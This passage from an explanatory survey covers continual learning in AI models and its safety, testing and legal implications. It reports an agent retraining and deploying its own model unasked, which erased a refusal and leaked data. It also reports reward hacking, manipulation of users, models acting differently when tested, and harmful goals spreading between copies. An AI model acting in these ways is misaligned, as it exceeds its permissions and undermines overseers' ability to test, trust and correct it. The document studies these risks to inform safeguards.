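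In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a fixed program decide which of a model's edits to itself to keep. The model had only 0.8 billion weights, and the best version raised its accuracy on a standard set of school maths problems from 11.8% to 62.2%. The original model failed to finish about 90% of its answers, so an edit that stopped it from repeating itself could help a great deal. In one version of the test, random edits did about as well as the model's own, with best scores of 32.8% and 31.9%. On a harder set of problems, the model's edits did better than random ones.

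The small model showed little understanding of its edits. Its explanation for one was "The cost of one chair is $11", which it had copied from an answer to a practice question. Reviewers therefore can't rely on the reasons the model gives for its changes.

In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) came closer to continual learning by having each edited model write the next edit. Over five rounds, Qwen3.8 27B improved from 76.30% to 77.75% on unseen maths problems, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. The fifth round produced no improvement. Each edit could change a grid of weights by at most 10% of its overall size, so five edits could change it by up to 61% of its original size (1.1⁵ − 1).

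All three papers measured performance on maths, and Ling and colleagues acknowledge that self-editing could introduce behaviour that a maths test would miss. Refusals would be worth checking because earlier research, cited by Fan and colleagues, found that they depend on a single direction in a model's internal activity. If that direction overlapped with the one the model weakened to shorten its answers, the edit could weaken refusals too. Fan and colleagues call for a safety evaluation and human approval before anyone uses a model that has changed itself.

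### An agent that replaced its own model

In these experiments, researchers asked the model to change itself. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular on 16 September 2026, describes a coding agent that changed itself without being told to. One copy of an open model powered the agent, and another copy powered an application that the agent had to maintain.

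The application translated plain English into kelp, a database query language that Irregular had invented. It initially got none of the test queries right. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instruction did not mention training, changing weights or releasing a new model. But the agent had access to the application's code, tests and training tools and to the model's weights, and it could deploy a new version.

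The agent traced the wrong outputs to the model that both copies shared, trained that model further and deployed it. The new version then powered both the application and future copies of the agent.

Whether an agent proposed fine-tuning depended strongly on the model's ability and its surroundings. Agents were more likely to propose it when they had training tools and weights, and less likely when there was a clear fix within the application. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training. They completed the whole update less reliably than they proposed it.

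The setup made this outcome easier because the model could not already know an invented language, and everything needed to teach it the language was available. The result shows that an ordinary repair request can lead to an unrequested model update. It does not show how often this happens in companies, many of which would not give a coding agent direct control over the model it runs on.

Irregular also showed that the updated model could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the original source, and that this kind of self-modification removed a refusal the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and coding agent that used the shared model.

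The same repair could therefore cause both a leak and a loss of safety. Suppose an agent trains on an application's logs, one of which contains Hannah's top price. Once the price is in the weights, access rules on the logs no longer protect it. The company may not know which logs the agent used, so it could struggle to honour a deletion request. Anyone who can see the new model's probabilities could compare them with those of the public original. If the logs contain many helpful answers and few refusals, the same training could also make the model less likely to refuse.

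The next coding agent would start with these changes and might choose the data for another update. Irregular points out that a company may permit training and deployment as separate tasks without approving the combination.

### How an agent's goals might change

Irregular's agent changed the model to complete its task, which is not evidence that the agent had acquired a new goal. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), part of the series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, argues that goals could change too. It predicts that the greatest danger will come from updates that people can't read and that can take a model arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested.

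Before release, developers can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour. After release, a system that keeps learning trains on whatever work people give it, and its training rewards doing that work well. The post compares this to people learning on the job, where someone paid by the hour may become less honest about their time and a salesperson may become more manipulative. It also cites an experiment that trained an agent to do a simulated student's homework without obvious signs of AI use.

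Two results provide some evidence for this concern. Williams and colleagues' model learned to manipulate simulated users who rewarded it, and Cursor's Composer learned to exploit its reward in a live product. Both models changed their behaviour in the settings where training rewarded the change, but the results do not show that either had acquired a goal it would pursue elsewhere.

An agent might also revise its goals by thinking about them. The researcher Richard Ngo uses "value systematisation" for a process in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as examples of a simpler, broader value. A person with ordinary moral views might become a utilitarian, who cares mainly about maximising welfare. Utilitarianism could lead them to care more about animals, but an extreme version could also justify killing everyone to end suffering.

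The post suggests several things that could prompt an agent to reconsider its goals:

- Two goals conflict, such as being helpful and being honest, and the agent decides which matters more.
- The developer encourages reflection, as Anthropic does in the document that sets out Claude's values.
- The agent meets a situation in which human preferences are unclear.
- A new belief undermines an old value. For example, an agent that values conscious welfare might come to doubt that consciousness exists.

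Without memory, any conclusion disappears when the conversation ends. An agent that keeps learning could save it and apply it to later work.

One objection is that an agent can think about how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile. Developers may also train agents not to question their instructions. According to the post, planning is likely to involve questioning smaller goals at times, so even an agent built purely for ability would probably have the habit. The post also notes that the habit may not extend to the agent's highest goals, and that several other researchers disagree with its view of what causes value systematisation.

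The case for this kind of change rests largely on analogies with human thinkers, so it remains a conjecture. In the closest experimental result, which is much narrower, the refund agent simulated by Shao and colleagues learned a bad rule from its ratings but showed no sign of having reconsidered its goals. Reflection could also improve an agent's values, and the post expresses hope that better character training will keep harmful conclusions from taking over.

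### Spread between copies

Copies of a model can influence one another when they read the same notes or receive the same training. Coding agents that share an instruction file already influence one another in a simple way. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also describes "spiral personas", chatbot characters that persuaded users to start them in new chats and to share prompts that helped other people do the same. People had to carry those personas from one chat to another, but a shared memory could transfer them directly.

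The post cites Alex Mallen's argument that some goals are especially likely to spread. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to give future copies the same goal, because they could help achieve it, while an agent that only wants to finish today's task does not.

*Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies this argument to the reports that AI companies publish about their models' dangers. Redwood argues that tests before release may miss a harmful goal that is rare or appears only in real work, and that the goal could then spread.

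An invented example shows how the rate of spread determines whether a rare harmful goal becomes common. Suppose one session in 10,000 produces such a goal. A developer who runs 1,000 tests has a 90% chance of seeing no cases. If each affected session then passes the goal to two others on average, one case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round. If the average is half a session, the chain soon dies out. Redwood does not estimate this average, and its concern depends on the average sometimes exceeding one.

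Redwood considers the spread of harmful goals during use the most plausible way for a model to start working consistently against its developers in the near future, though still quite unlikely with current models. A model that acquired such goals during use would not have to hide them throughout testing, unlike a model that had them from the start.

For a time, xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Redwood Research treats this as an example of a character trait that spread through the internet while the model was in use. The case comes from a deployed product, but a repeated persona is not evidence of a long-term goal or of a plan to influence other copies of the model.

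Laboratory work has also shown that instructions can spread through an agent's memory. But in *MemoryDojo*, an attacker supplied those instructions, and the agents did not develop them as goals.

Redwood examined reports from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Meta. Only Anthropic's report, on Claude Mythos, addressed this kind of spread. Anthropic's main reassurance was that Mythos was not good enough at making long-term plans and secretly carrying them out. Redwood largely agreed, but expects that limitation to disappear soon. It wants companies to treat spread as a separate risk and to stop assuming that a model's motives at release will last throughout its use.

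A company could reply that its earlier models never tried to spread harmful goals, so a slightly better model in a similar setting probably won't either. Redwood agrees that this would be reasonable evidence if the settings were similar, but says the evidence weakens as models become more capable. Another objection is that a model that had not planned ahead would probably make its first attempt at a bad moment and get caught. Redwood answers that a model without a good opportunity might wait, and that catching one attempt would not rule out a later success.

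These replies are good reasons not to treat a clean record as proof of safety, but they are not evidence that models have made such attempts. The risk also depends on how the system is built, because a harmful goal has fewer ways to reach other copies when each copy has its own memory and weights. Readable notes would help people notice the goal, but according to the post on continual learning, text files are also easier for an agent to copy than weights.

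## Testing and approving a system that keeps changing

A safety test result applies only to the version tested, and a model that learns from its users starts to differ from that version with its first update. If it learns separately from each user, there may soon be thousands of untested versions.

### Why release tests go out of date

Fazl Barez, one of Pacchiardi's co-authors, explains the problem in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). An imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, passes its tests at release and then changes over six months of use. Barez describes three ways this could happen:

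- Security researchers discuss software flaws with CodeBot for good reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them.
- Users who object to a refusal often turn out to have a legitimate purpose, so training on their satisfaction makes CodeBot refuse less often.
- CodeBot learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and is more cautious with them than with ordinary users.

The second is the best supported, because Williams and colleagues' model learned to give harmful advice when it was trained on approval. The third is a conjecture. Barez also thinks continual learning at scale is some way off for the most capable models.

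Testing more often would help, but many safety methods are too expensive to repeat constantly. Stephanie Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* lists several that assume a static model, including fixed benchmarks, red-teaming (in which people try to provoke bad behaviour) and the model cards that report the results. The list also includes the reinforcement learning that developers use to make a model behave well, which is a large and costly part of training.

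Conversations from repeated tests can also end up in the data for the next update, and the model may then learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. The developer can reduce this risk by testing a copy of the model and deleting the copy afterwards.

Chan suggests two methods that might still work. One is to run classifiers on the live system, including some that need little compute because they read the model's internal activity. The other, metamorphic testing, checks that an answer stays the same when the question changes in a way that shouldn't matter. For example, a self-driving car should obey the same traffic laws by day and by night. A tester can check this without knowing the current laws, so the test still works after they change, but a car that makes the same mistake by day and by night also passes. Chan notes that neither method has a track record with continual learning and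 that both are probably insufficient.

### Testing histories of use

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test every update when a general-purpose system learns separately from each user. They propose testing the trajectories that a system can take as it learns. A trajectory is the series of "behavioural profiles" that follows from one history of use. Each profile consists of the system's capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as refusing or telling the truth) at one point in time.

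Before release, evaluators would put copies of the system through many long histories in a sandbox, a closed test environment. Some histories would follow a script, which might include attacks. In others, simulated users would react to the system's answers, or the system would pick its own next task. Each copy would learn from feedback as it would in real use. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause its learning and test its capabilities and propensities.

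The proposal doesn't estimate how much testing it would require. As a hypothetical example, suppose evaluators run 200 histories of 100 sessions each and test the system after every ten sessions. They would need 20,000 simulated sessions and 2,000 rounds of testing, compared with one round for a frozen model. Even if the system fails in none of the 200 histories, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence), or 15,000 users in a million.

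The histories also have to be long enough. The refund agent that Shao and colleagues simulated behaved well for about 60 conversations before it learned to associate refunds with good ratings. A sandbox test that stopped after 50 conversations would have missed the change.

The developer can also use the sandbox results to train a predictive monitor. Each training example pairs the system's state and its next interactions with the profile evaluators measured afterwards. Once the system is in use, the monitor forecasts how each copy's profile will change, so the developer can intervene early. Bigelow and colleagues have built such a forecasting model for changes within a single conversation, which is an easier case because those changes disappear when the conversation ends.

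Two obstacles could make such forecasts unreliable. The first is chaos, in which tiny differences grow until prediction becomes impossible, as in long-range weather forecasting. A difference between two copies that grows by 10% per session is 117 times as large after 50 sessions, while one that shrinks by 10% per session falls to 0.5% of its original size. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore favour "contractive" update rules, which make differences shrink.

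The second obstacle is that a system may settle into one of several stable patterns of behaviour, depending on its early experience. For example, an agent's saved notes influence its later actions, which can produce more notes of the same kind. Every sandbox test might end in a harmless pattern, while a rare sequence of inputs or a deliberate attack leads to a dangerous one. Harmless results therefore cannot rule out the danger, however many there are, although a single dangerous result would prove that it exists.

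Developers could also limit how much a system learns before its next test, so that it stays within the range where forecasts are reliable. An automatic "circuit-breaker" could pause or reverse learning when the monitor becomes uncertain. These ideas come from a research proposal that includes no experiments to show how well they work. The proposal's most practical recommendation is to start with today's memory systems, which already change as they are used.

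### One update, step by step

A developer who releases one shared snapshot a week has an easier task, because they can test each version before most people use it. Suppose the provider of Hannah's assistant updates its shared weights this way.

The provider first selects the update set. Filters can remove phone numbers and obvious abuse, and limiting each person's contribution reduces leakage and poisoning. Hannah's top price for the warehouse would probably still get through, and so would thousands of harmless requests that together weaken the model's refusals. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, calls for records that link each experience to the model version, the instruction, the outcome and any human intervention. These records don't stop a bad example from entering the update, but they make its effects easier to trace.

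Next, the provider adds canaries and trains a candidate from a copy of the current snapshot, while users stay on the old version. The provider can abandon the candidate if training becomes unstable or if its answers move too far from the old ones, though a model that has learned one false claim may show neither sign.

The provider then tests the candidate on harmful requests, and on harmless ones in case it has started to refuse too much. To test for leakage, the provider should compare the candidate with the current snapshot, as an outsider could. Canaries can show that the update exposes records like them, but a real secret may be more exposed than any canary. Safety tests can also miss a falsehood on a subject they don't cover, or harmful advice that the model gives only to a few vulnerable users.

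A release to a small share of users can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, such as a broken tool. It is poor at revealing faults that users like, as OpenAI found with the sycophantic GPT-4o. It can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 5,000 conversations has only a 39% chance of including a case, and someone still has to notice it. Even a small trial counts as a release for privacy purposes, because one of the users might be an attacker.

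After the full release, the provider continues to monitor the system through classifiers, complaints and changes in measures such as the refusal rate. This works best for catching sudden problems. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a monitor set up for the original version may raise false alarms about things the system has since learned to do well and miss new kinds of failure. So the provider has to check the monitor as well as the model.

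If something goes wrong, the provider can roll back to an earlier snapshot. This restores the old behaviour but can't retrieve information that has already leaked or remove notes that the faulty version saved in users' stored memories. If a fault entered with update 10 and nobody noticed until update 40, restoring the snapshot from update 9 discards what the system learned in 31 updates. The provider could repeat the later updates without the bad data, but would have to test the result again.

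### How small declines add up

A slow decline can pass every step of this process. Suppose the gate blocks any update that lowers the refusal rate for harmful requests by more than 0.5 percentage points. If every weekly update lowers the rate by exactly 0.5 points, all of them pass and the rate falls by 26 points in a year.

| Version | Refusal rate | Fall from the previous version | Fall from the original |
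|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 97.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Update 2 | 97.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Update 3 | 96.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Update 26 | 85.0% | 0.5 points | 13.0 points |
| Update 52 | 72.0% | 0.5 points | 26.0 points |

By the end, the model complies with 28% of harmful requests, 14 times as many as at the start. If the gate also required every version to stay within one percentage point of the original, it would block update 3.

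Small declines are also hard to measure. If a tester gives each version a separate set of 1,000 harmful requests, chance alone typically shifts the difference between their refusal rates by about 0.6 points, enough to hide a half-point decline. Detecting one reliably would take roughly 11,000 requests per version. The 26-point fall from the original would be obvious with 100 requests per version.

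Drug regulators call a similar problem bio-creep. If each new treatment only has to be almost as good as the last, a series of approvals can lead to a treatment that is much worse than the first. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated this for medical software. Prediction accuracy regularly declined under approval policies that did not control the overall rate of mistaken approvals. Two policies that controlled this rate limited the decline and still approved most of the useful changes.

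The overall error rate matters because mistakes accumulate. If a test passes 5% of harmful updates, the chance that at least one of 52 gets through is 93%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that methods for controlling this error over time assume that the data's distribution stays the same. A hospital's patients and treatments change, so the guarantee may not hold there.

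Experiments with driving software confirm that the choice of reference version matters. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated route-planning models on one group of real driving situations at a time. Across 12 runs, one planner performed worse in interactive simulation than the version first deployed. Backward transfer, a standard measure of forgetting that uses a different reference point, did not detectably change. A developer who relied on that measure could have approved an update that made the product worse.

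The original version isn't always the right standard, however. It may have refused too many harmless requests, in which case a lower refusal rate could be an improvement. The developer can then choose a new reference version, but each change of reference allows a further decline, so someone other than the team that wants to release the update should approve the change.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a broader version of this rule, a "drift bound", which would trigger new tests whenever a model moves too far from its tested state. Choosing what to measure is difficult because a new writing style could change almost every answer harmlessly, while a dangerous change to one answer in a thousand would barely affect the average.

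### Readable notes compared with weights

People can supervise learning more easily when the system stores what it learns as text. If an agent saves a harmful instruction, someone can read the note, find the session it came from and delete the note without affecting the others. Barez compares removing a harmful pattern from a model's weights to brain surgery, and says nobody yet knows how to remove one reliably.

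The advantage is limited because a harmful note may look harmless. In Shao and colleagues' study, the notes that made a coding agent less likely to refuse were strategies for fixing software, and a reviewer reading them one by one would probably have kept most. Large systems also produce too many notes to read. One person spending 30 seconds on each of 100,000 notes would need 833 hours. Deletion works only if the developer also finds every summary and copy. Some systems also store memories as lists of numbers that people can't read.

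Text also limits what a system can learn. It suits facts, preferences and explicit procedures. In the experiments in *Learning on the Job* (2026), for example, an agent with frozen weights could receive the correct sequence of actions after it failed a task. It is harder to write down how to recognise a tumour on a scan or understand an unfamiliar accent. Notes also take up space in the prompt, and they help only if the system retrieves them at the right time.

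In prompt optimisation, a second model rewrites the system's standing instructions using scored examples of the system's answers. People can read everything the system has learned this way, but one prompt can hold only a limited number of lessons, and the method does not yet work as well as reinforcement learning on the weights.

A developer could therefore keep facts about particular customers in notes and use the weights for broad skills learned from many people. The limits of private training are already a reason to do this. Companies whose tools rely on readable notes would have a further reason to keep using notes, since they would have to rebuild those tools to switch to weight updates.

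For whatever remains in the weights, Barez suggests checking the parts of the model that produce refusals as well as the refusals themselves. If researchers could identify, say, 50 features responsible for refusing, they could check them after every batch of updates. This might take less work than trying thousands of prompts and could reveal problems earlier. But current methods describe a fixed model, and researchers lack mature tools for following a feature through many updates. A model might also learn to comply with requests it should refuse while leaving those features intact.

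### The law on systems that learn after approval

The EU's AI Act has rules for systems that continue to learn, but only for those it classes as high-risk, such as systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment or medical devices. *Article 15* (European Commission website) requires them to perform consistently throughout their life. Paragraph 4 addresses feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a hiring system's rankings might help a company decide whom to interview. If the system then learns from which candidates the company hired, an early bias could reinforce itself. Developers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and deal with any loops that remain.

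*Article 43*, on the same website, requires a high-risk system to undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and a new one after any "substantial modification". Under paragraph 4, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that the assessment must have covered those changes. For most stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

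The exception does not state how much a system may change in total. A provider might argue that it covers a series of small declines declared in advance, although the duty to perform consistently suggests a limit on the total. According to the Commission's website, a recent law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has amended Article 43, and the text displayed there is not yet up to date.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The second group includes medical devices, according to the National Law Review. The Omnibus gives delays in preparing technical standards and national assessment arrangements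 as reasons for relief.

An example in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) shows how hard the exception may be to apply. A retailer regularly retrains its hiring tool on the latest year of applications, which slightly changes how well the tool works for different demographic groups. It is unclear whether this counts as a substantial modification, and in June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the subject. Schnurr's paper comes from a think-tank project that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

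In another example, a hospital uses a system that scores patients' risk before surgery. The maker updates it under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But a second company's system uses those scores to decide when to raise an alarm after surgery, and the new scores may fall outside the range that second system was tested on. The update would probably be lawful without a new assessment, yet it could make the second system less safe. The tests an update must pass before release therefore need to cover any systems that depend on the model.

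US regulators used to approve machine-learning medical software only in a fixed form. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a more flexible approach in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The FDA therefore reviews the manufacturer's plan, whereas the provider of a hiring tool in the EU generally checks its own.

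Most chatbots and coding assistants fall outside both sets of rules unless someone uses them for a regulated purpose. Schnurr notes that a general-purpose system usually has no original assessment to compare its later versions with. In an opinion article for Mint, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal proposes relying on liability instead. Developers would have to build safety training that survives continual learning, and the organisations that use the models would be strictly liable for any later harm. This would encourage those organisations to be careful, but they may be unable to detect that a model is slowly ceasing to refuse requests it should refuse, which the developer could have measured.

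### What freezing costs

Strict approval has its own risks, because it can prevent developers from correcting a model. A frozen coding assistant keeps repeating mistakes that a user has already corrected, and a frozen medical model becomes less accurate as patients and treatments change. Some safety measures, such as deleting a person's data or blocking a new attack, also require updates.

Suppose a hospital model treats 1,000 patients a day and a known fault harms one in 10,000. If approving a correction takes 90 days, the fault harms an average of nine people in the meantime. Suppose instead that the hospital could install the correction immediately, but with a 10% chance of introducing a new fault that harms one patient a day. If the hospital finds and reverses the bad update after three days, the expected harm is 0.3 people. If that takes 90 days, the expected harm is nine, the same as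 waiting for approval. Faster approval is therefore safer only if the hospital can detect and reverse a bad update quickly.

*Position* (2026) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning should keep learning after release when they still receive a measurable reward, such as whether a programmer accepts a suggestion. But a measurable reward can encourage the wrong behaviour, as Cursor found when Composer learned to avoid difficult edits.

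A system also doesn't have to learn automatically to be corrected. A developer can keep a model frozen, prepare a new version when someone finds a fault, and put it through a fast approval process. The case for automatic learning is stronger where conditions change faster than people can prepare and test new versions, but test results also go out of date soonest under those conditions.
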